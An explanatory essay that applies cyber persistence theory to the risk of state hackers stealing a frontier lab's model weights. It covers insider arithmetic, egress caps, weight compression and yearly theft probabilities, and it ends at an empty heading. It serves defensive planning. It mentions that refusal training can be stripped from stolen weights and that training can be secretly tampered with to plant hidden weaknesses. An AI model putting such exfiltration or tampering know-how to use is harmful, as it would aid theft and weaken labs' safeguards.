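# Persistent engagement theory and the security of frontier AI labs against state intrusion

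## Model weights, state hackers and what it means to assume compromise

Persistent engagement is the approach of US Cyber Command, the military command for operations in computer networks. It means operating against hostile hackers continuously, below the level of armed conflict, instead of waiting for an attack and threatening to punish it. The approach rests on cyber persistence theory, in which the scholars Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett argue that states are always within reach of one another's networks and that threats will not stop them from breaking in. If states never stop trying, perhaps one will eventually succeed against a frontier lab (a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of the day), and the lab should plan for that. Whether this follows depends on what there is to steal, who is trying to steal it, and what counts as success.

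### What a thief gets with the weights

An AI model such as the one behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers called weights. The developer trains the model by running huge quantities of text through it and adjusting each weight a little at a time until the model predicts the text well. Together, the weights encode what the model can do, so anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer.

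*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American policy research organisation RAND, sets out the case for guarding the weights, and much later work builds on it. A frontier model takes up terabytes, so it would fit on a handful of ordinary hard drives. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Training GPT-4 also took computing work that would have kept a single graphics chip busy for thousands of years. These numbers are now old, and the dollar figures leave out salaries and infrastructure. RAND estimates that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief also needs to know the architecture, the arrangement of calculations that uses the weights, but may be able to infer it from them. The thief would not have to pay for the data, the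 training chips or the years of research, because the victim has already done so.

Customers ordinarily have no access to the weights. They send text to the developer's servers and get text back, and the developer can log or block their requests or close their accounts. The developer can do none of this when the model runs on someone else's machines. Labs also train their models to refuse dangerous requests. A stolen copy keeps those refusals, but whoever holds the weights can remove them with further training. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, made this point in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, published as *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

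Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer, asked whether the loss matters much if a better model comes out a few months later. Nevo said it depends on the thief's purpose. In a race for economic advantage, a stolen model does become outdated, though it might still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If the worry is that someone will use the model to do something terrible, a newer model elsewhere does not reduce that danger.

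### How a state differs from a criminal

A criminal gang wants a return on its time and can move on if one company proves too difficult. A state that wants a particular lab's model has fewer substitutes and can be patient. The SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, shows what patience can achieve. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo attributes it to a group working for Russia's foreign intelligence service. The intruders got into the update mechanism of SolarWinds, a software supplier, so that about 18,000 organisations installed a backdoor along with a routine update. This was a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker compromises something the target buys or downloads. From those organisations the intruders chose more than 200, including Microsoft, the Pentagon and NATO. Their malware stayed inactive for about two weeks before contacting its controllers, a human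 operator ran each intrusion by hand, and some 14 months passed before anyone caught them.

States also have better access to zero-days, which are software flaws that the vendor and the wider security community have not yet found or fixed. Criminals use them too, but under Chinese regulations, as Nevo describes them, researchers and companies with any presence in China must report the flaws they find to the government, which passes them to its own hacking units. RAND adds that outsiders often judge a defence by what it would cost to buy or build the tools to beat it, for example $500,000 for a flaw in a web browser. A state that already owns the tools pays only the much smaller cost of using them again.

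Insiders are people with legitimate access, including employees, contractors and the staff of cloud providers. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that they need less technical skill than other attackers because they already have access. A state may recruit them, and RAND's catalogue of methods includes bribery, extortion and getting a candidate hired. In the interview from Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo supposes that 50 people can read the full weights and the chief executive is 98 per cent sure of each person's loyalty. The chance that all 50 stay loyal is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent, so a leak is more likely than not. The 98 per cent is only an illustration, and the calculation treats each person's choice as independent of the others', but even at 99.5 per cent the chance of at least one leak is 22 per cent. Labs should therefore let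 very few people copy the weights, however many need to use them.

Finally, a state can send people to the building. Some physical methods are cheap enough for anyone. A USB cable with a hidden transmitter, which gives an attacker remote control of the computer it is plugged into, sells for $180. A state can also use wiretaps, give its agents legal cover and, in extreme cases, carry out an armed break-in.

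It is hard to say how often such operations succeed. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the great majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders cannot check this, but if it is even roughly right, a count of published cases understates the threat by a large but unknown amount.

### Attackers and defences on one scale

"A state" is too broad a category to plan against, because the same government may assign a few analysts to one target and a thousand to another. RAND therefore sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC) and defences into five security levels (SL). Each level should stop attackers of the same number, so SL3 should stop OC3 attackers.

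| Level | Attacker (OC) | Rough size of one operation | Defence (SL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| 2 | OC2: professionals taking opportunities | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professionals |
| 3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but real access | SL3: likely stops syndicates or insiders |
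| 4 | OC4: standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4: likely stops most standard state operations |
| 5 | OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with state resources | SL5: could plausibly stop most top-priority operations |

RAND's wording is more cautious for the higher security levels in the table. It says an SL1 system "can likely" thwart its attackers, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart most of its attackers. An OC5 operation also has a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation. The leading states can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but only the handful they care about most are OC5, so the security level a lab needs depends largely on how badly a state wants its model.

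RAND's 2024 scale ranks attackers by their people and money, which may now be poorer guides to what an attacker can do. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that AI systems as of April 2026 made offensive hacking far more widely available than the chatbots of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. A small team with good AI agents may therefore belong at least one class higher than its budget suggests.

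### What else a lab has to protect

The weights are a lab's most concentrated asset, but an intruder may want something else. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for labs that expect attacks from the most capable states, also lists research and software, the data that goes into models, and their output.

Algorithmic knowledge means the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares the theft of this knowledge with the theft of weights. Stolen weights are useful at once, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Algorithmic knowledge is also much harder to secure, because it is spread across code, documents, conversations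 and people's memories. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, compares the size of a frontier model's weights, about 2 terabytes, with that of a damaging leak of recent secrets, about 1 kilobyte, or a short email. Dean calls this a difference of around a million times, but the two figures imply two billion. A lab might sensibly protect its weights and its research at different security levels.

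An intruder could also tamper with training, secretly altering a model, its training data or its code so that the finished model carries a hidden weakness. A lab that watches only for large files leaving its network would miss this. Systems in use need protection as well. An attacker may want to shut them down, and a rival can collect a model's answers and train another model on them. This technique, called distillation, copies some of the model's ability without obtaining its weights.

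### Deterrence, and the habit of assuming a breach

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act. Deterrence by punishment threatens consequences afterwards, such as sanctions, indictments or a counter-attack, as when a town prosecutes bank robbers. Deterrence by denial convinces the attacker that the attempt will fail or will take more effort or risk than the prize is worth, as when a bank fits a time lock to its vault.

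A lab mostly cannot punish a state for hacking it. It can only ask a government to impose sanctions, and cyber persistence theory holds that such threats do little against hacking short of war. A lab can spend money on denial, but deterring a state this way is difficult. The state has already paid for its zero-days and its intelligence service, so one more operation costs it little, and the lab's defences must be very good before an attempt looks like a waste of money. Good defences may still stop an attacker they failed to discourage.

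Assuming breach means designing defences as if an intruder were already inside part of the network. The US National Security Agency's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) lists "assume breach" as a principle of the security architecture that a presidential order requires US federal agencies to adopt. The NSA's earlier *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), written with the FBI and agencies in four allied countries, gives similar advice to organisations that run AI systems built by others. It recommends a mindset "which assumes a breach is inevitable or has already occurred".

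In practice, the network checks every access request, each account can reach only what its user needs, and monitoring looks for unusual behaviour. These measures are meant to stop an intruder from stealing the most valuable files, much as a ship's bulkheads can stop a leak in one compartment from sinking the ship. Engineers can build this way without believing that a spy is already in the network, and the principle does not imply that a spy who gets in will succeed.

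### Three claims in one phrase

"Assume eventual state compromise" can mean three things. The first is constant attempts, meaning that states will keep trying to break into a lab regardless of what anyone threatens. The second is a foothold, meaning that an intruder will at some point gain unauthorised access to some of the lab's systems, but not to the weights. The third is weight theft, meaning that a state will copy the full weights to a place the lab does not control. An intruder may keep a foothold for years without getting near the weights, and an insider may take the weights without any outsider having broken in first.

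The claims also call for different spending. Against constant attempts, it is useful to buy a login system that requires a physical key, so that a password a state's hackers obtain with a convincing email is worthless on its own. If the hackers get past that and control an engineer's laptop, the lab depends on whether the laptop can reach the machines that hold the weights, and on how fast data can leave them. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the lab caps outgoing traffic at 1 gigabyte a day, copying them takes 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. Once the weights are on a server abroad, keys and caps no longer help. The lab then depends on money it spent earlier on finding out quickly which model was stolen, on arrangements with the government, and on preparing the people whom the model's misuse could hurt.

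Experts agree much more on some of these claims than on others. Official guidance treats an attacker's foothold as the normal case. Dean reports that security professionals polled anonymously at AI security workshops strongly agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. This forecast came from people who chose to attend such workshops, at a time when Dean judged leading American start-ups to be at SL2. RAND's interviewees disagreed sharply about what it would take to hold off the strongest states. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

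## Cyber persistence theory and its case against deterrence

Three American scholars developed cyber persistence theory in close contact with US Cyber Command, the military command that adopted it. Richard Harknett, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, was scholar in residence at the command until the end of 2016. Michael Fischerkeller was a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the US government. Emily Goldman was a strategist at Cyber Command when the three published their book, *Cyber Persistence Theory*, in 2022.

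Fischerkeller and Harknett had published an early version of the argument in the journal Orbis in 2017 as *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace*. It argued against the strategy that the United States had followed since 2011, which combined threats of retaliation with restraint in its own operations. In a one-page summary, *Toward a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace*, Fischerkeller (2017) argued that deterrence tries to keep opponents apart by threatening force, but connected networks make contact between them inevitable. He added that a government has to know whom to threaten, and skilled hackers can hide who they are. He concluded that the United States should run its own operations continuously to gain advantages and begin to define what counts as responsible behaviour.

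### From connected networks to constant hacking

The reasoning behind the 2017 paper's conclusion became more systematic over the next few years. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2020), in *Cyber Persistence Theory, Intelligence Contests and Strategic Competition*, modelled this reasoning on Kenneth Waltz's theory of international politics. Waltz began with anarchy, the absence of any government above states. Since no one will rescue a state in trouble, each has to look after itself, and a state that fails to balance the power of others may not survive.

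Fischerkeller and Harknett give interconnectedness the role that Waltz gave anarchy. A state whose networks join everyone else's is in constant contact with every other actor on them, in the sense that they are always within reach of each other. Unlike an army, which has to get to a border before it can threaten anyone, a hacker on the same network is already in range.

Networks have weaknesses throughout. Cyber persistence theory counts people and procedures among them as well as software, so an employee who trusts a forged email is a vulnerability too. A hacker needs few resources to get started and can reach valuable things such as designs, money and personal records. The internet as a whole is also hard to break, so a state can exploit weaknesses on a large scale without worrying that it will wreck a system it also needs.

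A state in this position has to assume that its economic, political and military strength is exposed. If it holds back, others keep gaining at its expense. Fischerkeller and Harknett argue that its only logical course is to persist in seizing the initiative, by finding and closing its own weaknesses before anyone uses them and exploiting those of its opponents. They call this a structural imperative rather than an incentive because it follows from the environment itself, not from a government's preferences or its weighing of benefits and drawbacks. Governments can still ignore the imperative, but according to the theory, those that do will lose ground.

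According to cyber persistence theory, most state hacking is exploitation rather than coercion. Coercion works by influencing someone's choices, as when one government threatens another with sanctions unless it changes a policy. Exploitation can succeed without the victim choosing anything, as when a spy copies an aircraft design.

States also have reason to keep their hacking below the level of armed attack. They can gain a good deal there, and a cyberattack as destructive as a bombing would entitle the victim to respond with conventional weapons in self-defence. Fischerkeller and Harknett call the resulting pattern "agreed competition". The agreement is tacit, and its limits come from what states do and avoid doing.

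Harknett told Fifth Domain (2017), a news outlet covering military cyber affairs, that planners in this environment have to assume that someone, somewhere, is working against them all the time, though not that every actor is. This supports the claim that attempts are constant, and the planning assumption would suit a frontier lab as well as a government. But nothing in the argument so far shows how often attempts succeed.

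### Gains taken without bargaining

In cyber persistence theory, a successful exploitation is called a cyber fait accompli. Fischerkeller (2020), in *The Fait Accompli and Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace*, borrowed the idea from studies of territorial disputes, where one state takes something limited and bets that the loser will let it go instead of fighting. His example is Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. On land, such a state looks for gaps in its opponent's red lines, such as an imprecisely drawn border, while on a network it looks for weaknesses in the software and the people who use it.

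His 2020 definition covers a limited gain that the attacker keeps because the target relents instead of escalating. He gives the example of China's theft of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management. Harknett's 2023 slides, *How Strategy Must Align to Strategic Environments*, widened the definition to include gains kept because the target is unaware of the loss or unable to respond. The wider version fits espionage better, since a victim who has noticed nothing has not chosen to relent. Fischerkeller cites a 2013 finding by the security company Mandiant that Chinese operators had kept access to the networks they broke into for an average of 356 days. Stolen model weights would fit the wider definition closely, because the lab might not know that a copy exists and could not take it back if it found out.

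A single theft of this kind rarely changes much between two countries. Cyber persistence theory focuses on campaigns, in which small gains add up. According to Fischerkeller, North Korea stole $2 billion from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges by hacking and spent it on its weapons programmes, without having to coerce the United States.

He also uses the fait accompli to explain why clearer red lines would not help. In April 2017 the Microsoft Windows flaw known as EternalBlue, after the tool that exploited it, became public. Within seven months attackers had used it for ransomware, a purely destructive attack disguised as ransomware, theft from bank customers and cryptocurrency mining on other people's computers. A government would have had to predict each use to forbid it in advance, but a defender can find and repair the flaw without predicting any of them.

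### What the authors reject and what they keep

In 2017 Harknett told Fifth Domain that cyber operations "actually preclude deterrence", because deterrence succeeds when nothing happens, and in cyberspace something is always happening. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2021) make a narrower claim in *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for US Cyber Strategy*. They reject deterrence as the organising strategy for hacking short of armed conflict but keep it for crises and war. They note that no state had attacked the United States through cyberspace on a scale comparable to armed conflict, and they credit this to the threat of a response by any means, including conventional force. It is hard to be sure the threat was the reason, because states may also have seen little to gain from such an attack.

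Below that line, they see a problem with thresholds. If a government says exactly what it will punish, others operate just short of it, and if it stays vague, they infer that it would prefer not to act. Kenneth Rapuano, then a senior Pentagon official, described the same dilemma to the Senate in 2017.

The second difficulty is making the punishment severe enough. A threat deters only if the expected punishment outweighs the expected gain, and Fischerkeller and Harknett find all the usual American responses too weak. Studies they cite found that US economic sanctions succeed about 30 per cent of the time and that narrower "smart" sanctions change a target's behaviour 10 per cent of the time. Other researchers found little sign that criminal charges against foreign hackers slowed them down. States mostly responded to public accusations by becoming more careful. Meanwhile, the gains from theft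 accumulate as sanctions become less effective, and a country such as North Korea can use hacking to evade them.

The sanctions figures cover disputes of every kind, and even a 30 per cent success rate would be useful to a government with no better option. Still, if a state wants a lab's weights, the lab should not expect the threat of indictments or sanctions to keep that state's hackers away.

Cyber persistence theory treats deterrence by denial, like deterrence by punishment, as a tool for crises and war. Harknett (2017), in *Cyber Persistence*, a set of slides for the US National Academies, distinguishes a strategy of deterrence, in which a state communicates a promise to react, from a deterrence effect, in which an opponent is actually put off. Defence can produce the effect without anyone adopting the strategy, so a lab, which has only denial to work with, may still put off some attackers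 as a by-product of its security.

### What defence can do in the theory

Initiative persistence, the term cyber persistence theorists had settled on by 2021, means constantly trying to anticipate how others might exploit one's weaknesses before they do, while learning how to exploit theirs. A company can do only the first half, because US law does not let private firms break into other people's computers, including those of a foreign intelligence service.

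In cyberspace, Harknett told Fifth Domain, "you can defend, but you defend only in the moment". When a defender blocks an intrusion, the attacker loses little and can come back the next day with another method. Armies in the First World War could eventually wear each other out in the trenches, but a defender cannot exhaust a hacking unit that way. Harknett contrasts this with nuclear weapons, against which there is no defence, so security depends on persuading the enemy not to fire. A Cyber Command planner's review of the book, *Cyber Persistence Theory* (Ward, 2023), reports the same division into conventional, nuclear and cyber environments, each needing its own strategy.

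This doesn't imply that a particular defence will fail. Harknett said in the same interview that most of the work of anticipating vulnerability is "resiliency, defense and active defense", with countering and contesting opponents added "when necessary". In the 2021 paper, he and Fischerkeller called the Biden administration's new measures for protecting federal networks essential but insufficient as a national strategy, because a country that only defends leaves its opponents free to keep trying. A lab can only defend, because it has no lawful means of stopping its opponents from trying.

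Fischerkeller goes further on anticipation. He argues that a fait accompli fails in execution only if the defender saw it coming and prepared, though the victim may later undo it by taking back what it lost. His example is a serious flaw in Windows 10 that the US National Security Agency found and reported to Microsoft. Microsoft released a patch on 14 January 2020, which prevented attackers from using the flaw on any computer where the patch was installed. So the authors expect some thefts to fail because defenders anticipate them.

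The defender then has to secure its systems again, because software changes with each update, staff come and go, and repairs to old flaws don't protect against new ones. A lab that reached a high level of security in one year would have to keep rebuilding it, but would have the advantage of knowing its own systems better than an outsider does.

The texts are less clear about disconnection. In 2020 Fischerkeller and Harknett allowed that the condition of constant contact "falls away" if states cut themselves off from the interconnected environment, but Harknett's 2017 slides reject segmentation as an answer. The two statements are compatible if they concern whole countries, since a state that left the global network would lose most of what it uses the network for. A company could isolate just the few machines that hold the weights and keep its email and customer service online. Fischerkeller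 and Harknett, who write about states, do not discuss that case.

Fischerkeller and Harknett give private companies a role. In May 2018, Cisco's security researchers were sharing what they knew about the Russian malware VPNFilter with the FBI. On a single day, the FBI seized web domains it expected the hackers to use, Cisco published its findings, and a non-profit alliance of security firms received instructions for protecting customers. They present this as initiative persistence in practice, with a company finding the weakness and a government doing what the company could not.

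In his 2017 slides, Harknett also predicted that the most powerful advances in AI would come from either large corporations or China, and that control of the most powerful algorithms would be a political question that states would contest. He saw AI both as something to possess and as a new space to operate in, which would increase contact between opponents. He gave these points only a few lines at the end of the talk and offered no evidence, but they describe the position of a frontier lab in 2026 fairly well.

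### Cyber Command's 2018 vision

US Cyber Command turned the argument into doctrine in April 2018 with *Achieve and Maintain Cyberspace Superiority*. Goldman was responsible for the document, according to Militaire Spectator's *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2024), a Dutch review of the book. According to Fischerkeller and Harknett's *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation* (2018), the Command's planners start from the view that opponents operate against the United States continuously and below the threshold of armed conflict. The planners write that no target stays still, no capability works indefinitely, and good defences are possible but always at risk.

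The prescription is persistent engagement. Cyber Command would make American networks more resilient, "defend forward" as close as possible to where hostile activity begins, and contest opponents continuously. It expected many opponents to respond by moving people and money from attack to defence. The Pentagon's cyber strategy of the same year also committed the US military to disrupting malicious activity at its source, including activity short of armed conflict.

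The quick adoption is weak evidence that the theory is right, because the theorists and the planners were partly the same people. Harknett had worked at Cyber Command, Goldman was on its staff, and Fischerkeller and Harknett wrote their 2020 paper under a Cyber Command contract whose stated purpose was to support persistent engagement.

The idea nevertheless lasted beyond the administration that introduced it. In February 2022, General Paul Nakasone, then head of Cyber Command, called defend forward and persistent engagement "cornerstones" of its strategy, according to Harknett's 2023 slides. The National Defense Strategy of 2022 called for campaigns to frustrate competitors below the level of armed conflict. U.S. Cyber Command's *Our Mission and Vision* now lists the 2018 vision under "Foundational & Historical Documents", along with the national cyber strategies of 2018 and 2023. This suggests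 only that persistent engagement remains part of the Command's foundations in 2025 and 2026. That is less than the theory's proponents sought in 2021, when they urged the White House to make initiative persistence the central principle of national strategy and to organise civilian departments and companies around it.

### Objections, and how far they reach a company

Some critics think deterrence would work if the United States took it seriously. An article from NDU Press (2017), the publisher of the US National Defense University, argues that opponents expect the benefits of an attack to exceed the risk of retaliation because Washington has neither made strong enough threats nor backed them with action. Fischerkeller and Harknett answer that the United States has tried every instrument it is willing to use. Nobody would believe a threat to bomb a country for stealing trade secrets. The two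 sides disagree about what a bolder government could achieve, but both accept that the threats made so far have not worked, so the dispute makes little difference to a lab planning its security this year.

A second group of critics would define deterrence more broadly. Fischerkeller and Harknett name the political scientist Joseph Nye as a proponent of stretching the concept to cover cyberspace. Deterrence would then mean anything that makes a state believe an attack will do it more harm than good, including entanglement and norms as well as punishment and denial. Entanglement deters an attacker that depends on what it would damage. China would suffer if the American economy collapsed, for example, but North Korea would not. Norms deter a state when breaking an accepted rule would damage its reputation.

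Persistence theorists reply that a concept stretched this far explains little, and that states cannot simply declare norms into existence. *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining* proposes that norms develop through the process the economist Thomas Schelling described for informal agreements, in which each side learns what the other will and will not accept by observing its conduct.

A lab has no control over entanglement or norms, which depend on relations between governments. Entanglement also seems to protect less against theft than against sabotage, because a state can copy a model without harming the economy it trades with.

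The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to propose a national strategy, tried to combine the approaches. In March 2020 it recommended "layered cyber deterrence", which meant shaping other states' behaviour, denying them benefits and imposing costs on them, and included defend forward. Fischerkeller thought many of its recommendations were useful but reactive, a way of catching up after losses. He singled out two for quick adoption, research funding for emerging technologies and government-backed centres for the security of critical technology, because they would help the country find weaknesses early. A lab could benefit from both, whether or not the commission was right to call its strategy deterrence.

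George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace accepts the book's account of the problem but doubts its solution. The book proposes that the United States declare which systems are off-limits, use cyber operations against violators, and let customary international law develop from the exchange. In his review, *Prescribing a New Paradigm for Cyber Competition* (2022), Perkovich finds no explanation of why Russia, Iran or North Korea would go along. They gain a great deal from hacking and have little to lose, while American companies and the public have far more worth stealing. China might be more open to rules because it has its own intellectual property to protect, but he saw little chance of that in the political climate of 2022. The book also doesn't specify the countermeasures, which makes them hard to judge.

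These objections are to a plan for governments, and a lab could not carry out any part of it, but they still matter to a lab's planning. If Perkovich is right, a decade of persistent engagement may leave states trying as hard as before, which strengthens the claim that attempts are constant. He thinks persistent exploitation will keep harming companies as well as governments unless there is a diplomatic breakthrough.

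Concern about escalation predates the book. Fischerkeller and Harknett cite, among other works, Jason Healey's April 2018 article "Triggering the New Forever War in Cyberspace". If both sides operate constantly inside each other's networks, one may mistake spying for preparation for war, or go further than it intended. The Command's vision did not discuss escalation, which Fischerkeller and Harknett call a notable omission. They respond to the concern by arguing that the existing literature deals with occasional crises that might become wars, whereas states in agreed competition can increase or reduce the same activity without leaving that competition. Harknett said in his 2017 interview that American restraint had been the more escalatory policy because it encouraged others to go further.

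The record so far supports persistence theorists, as a critic writing in Lawfare concedes. But the critic worries that cyber competition, which has stayed stable through relatively calm decades, may not remain so as crises multiply. Only states' behavior can settle the question. A lab should still keep the possibility in mind, because in a serious crisis a government that had been content to copy a rival's models might prefer to disable or corrupt them.

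Another school disputes the theory's account of why hackers hold back. Erik Gartzke, Jon Lindsay and Joshua Rovner see state hacking as a contest between intelligence services, in which an attacker succeeds by deceiving people and systems and staying hidden afterwards. According to Fischerkeller and Harknett, who are responding to this view, Gartzke and Lindsay argue that the risk of exposure rises with the complexity of the target, and that a serious attack makes a thorough investigation more likely. Attackers therefore have some reason to avoid the most valuable targets. Fischerkeller and Harknett think this overlooks the cumulative strategic effect of many campaigns, but they accept that deception is essential to hacking and propose combining the two accounts.

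This is the most useful of the disagreements for a company. If intruders depend on staying hidden, a lab can make hiding harder and can deceive them in turn, for example by planting a file that looks like model weights and investigating anyone who opens it.

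## Does constant contact imply that a lab's weights will be stolen?

Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett wrote their theory about states, and nobody seems to have published a version for AI labs. The argument from constant contact to a stolen model is therefore a reconstruction. It needs five premises:

1. States can always reach the lab's networks and gain by exploiting them, so they keep trying.
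2. The lab has so many weak points, and they change so often, that some attempt gets in.
3. An intruder who gets in can reach the weights.
4. The intruder can move a full copy out of the lab's control.
5. This happens while the weights are still worth taking.

Only the claim about constant attempts comes from persistent engagement theory. If the lab also has many weak points, an attacker will probably gain a foothold. Stealing the weights requires the other conditions on the list, many of which depend on the lab's own choices, such as how many machines can read the weights. An insider with access to the weights doesn't need to break in but still has to get a copy out.

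### Attempts and footholds

Constant contact puts a lab within reach of every state, but a state still has to want that lab's model. The size of the reward makes this likely. In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Slayton (2017) judges an operation by its value to each side as well as its cost. If stealing GPT-4 had been worth the $78 million it reportedly cost to train, a standard $10 million state operation would have broken even with about a one-in-eight chance of success.

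In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considers it unlikely that AI will fundamentally change what hostile actors want, but highly likely that they will work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale.

An intrusion attempt is more likely to succeed when a system has more ways in. Slayton describes attackers and defenders racing to find flaws scattered at random through a system. Larger and more complex systems have more flaws, so defenders are unlikely to find every one first. Employees are also a way in. If each of a lab's 3,000 employees had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of falling for a forged email in a given year, there would be a 95 per cent chance that at least one of them did.

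Slayton puts most successful attacks down to poor management by the defenders and to the attackers' simpler goals, and she does not conclude that attackers usually win. Defenders have complete access to their own systems, and a well-run organisation can scan them continually and install updates quickly. Other scholars are divided. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do. Slayton thinks we can say who has the advantage only for a particular operation, with a particular goal, between particular opponents. For a lab, this means judging the break-in and the theft of the weights separately. Good management can make footholds rarer and shorter-lived, but a lab with thousands of employees can't plan on having none.

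### From a foothold to a copy

A lab can make its weights harder to reach by limiting how many people have access, by the same arithmetic that makes a foothold likely. If only 30 of the 3,000 employees have access, and each has one chance in a thousand of being fooled by a forged email, the chance that at least one of them is fooled is 3 per cent. A state would put more effort into those 30 people. If that raised each person's chance to one in a hundred, the figure would be 26 per cent, so the lab would also want a stolen login alone to not be enough to reach the weights.

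An intruder who starts elsewhere in the network has to work towards the weights without being noticed. Lennart Maschmeyer explains why this is hard in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). Hackers have to find and exploit a weakness in a system that someone else designed, then gain control and keep it until they have done what they came for, all in secret. He argues that they face a trade-off between speed, the intensity of the effect, and control over the system and what happens in it. If they hurry, they make mistakes. If they spread to more machines, someone is more likely to notice. A Belarusian antivirus company found Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, after it spread far beyond its target. Discovery usually means failure, because the victim can delete the malware and repair the flaw.

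Replying to his critic Jason Healey in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022), Maschmeyer adds that operations tend to become less effective as their goal becomes more important and urgent. A state that wants a new model while that model is still ahead has an important and urgent goal.

However, Maschmeyer studied operations that manipulate, disrupt or damage computer systems, and left out those that only collect information. Theft is easier in several ways. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, point out that a spy can act whenever an opportunity comes, unlike an army that needs the power to go out at a set time. The theft of records from the US Office of Personnel Management had to work only once. Discovery also comes too late if the data has already been copied out. The trilemma therefore constrains a thief only until the copy is out.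 It applies more fully to tampering, because the intruder has to hide the change until the altered model is in use and can't be sure how the model will then behave.

Slayton's best-known evidence also concerns sabotage. She estimates that Stuxnet cost the United States and Israel more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the Iranian programme by less than three months. The attackers needed to know how the centrifuges worked, and engineers had written little of that down. Weights are stored in files, so stealing them takes far less local knowledge. But if the lab isolates the machines that hold them, the thief may need a person on site, which Slayton calls expensive and risky.

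The last obstacle is the network connection out of the lab. Under a cap of 1 gigabyte a day, a thief would need 2,000 days to send out the file at full size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) showed that attackers could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100. Under the same cap, the theft would then take between 20 and 125 days, which is also how long the lab would have to notice it. A lab should therefore set its egress limit for the compressed size.

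### How yearly risks add up

Saying that a lab's weights will "eventually" be stolen suggests certainty without specifying the chance of theft in a given year or how that chance changes over time. If the chance is p every year, the chance of no theft over n years is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Over five years, a 5 per cent yearly chance adds up to 23 per cent, and a 20 per cent yearly chance adds up to 67 per cent.

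| Chance of theft in each year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% every year | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 20% every year | 67% | 89% | 99% |
| 20% at first, then half the previous year's | 34% | 35% | 35% |
| 20% at first, then 10%, 6.7%, 5% and so on (20% divided by the number of the year) | 39% | 46% | 53% |

In the first three rows, theft becomes certain in the long run, however small the yearly chance. The claim that a state will get in eventually rests on this calculation, which assumes that the yearly chance stays the same. If the lab halves the risk every year, the total chance of theft never passes about 35 per cent, even if states keep trying for ever.

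Theft becomes certain only if the yearly chances of it, added together over all future years, grow without limit. When the risk halves each year, the sum is no more than 40 per cent. In the last row the sum does grow without limit, but so slowly that the chance of theft reaches 90 per cent only after about 47,000 years, which makes the eventual certainty useless for planning.

Cyber persistence theory gives reasons to think that n is large, because states will not give up, but it does not give a value for p or imply that p stays constant. The yearly chance of theft depends on how likely each step is to succeed. Suppose an intruder has a 90 per cent chance of gaining a foothold in a given year, then a 30 per cent chance of reaching the weights, and then a 30 per cent chance of getting a copy out. Together these give an 8.1 per cent chance of theft a year, or 34 per cent over five years. If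 the foothold were certain, the five-year figure would rise only to 38 per cent. If the lab instead cut the chance of reaching the weights to 10 per cent, the figure would fall to 13 per cent. These numbers are invented, but with any similar set a lab gains more by accepting the foothold and spending on the later steps than by trying to prevent every break-in.

### A model's short useful life

Weights also lose value as open-weight models, which anyone may download, catch up. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in internal evaluations in 2025 that open models trailed the leading models by 6 to 10 months, and it has since measured narrower gaps. Once an equally good model is free, a thief has little reason to steal the older one, and a stolen copy adds little to the danger of misuse.

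If open models take eight months to match a new model, and the yearly chance of theft is 20 per cent, the chance that someone steals the model first is 14 per cent. At 5 per cent a year, it is 3 per cent. But the lab will have trained a new model by then, so a state always has a current model to target. Over five years, the chance of losing some current model is still 67 per cent if the yearly chance is 20 per cent. Each model's short life makes a slow operation less rewarding, but it doesn't make the lab safe. Models may also keep their lead for longer, as AISI warns that its measurements don't show whether open models will match the more recent jumps by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

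### Where the formula fails

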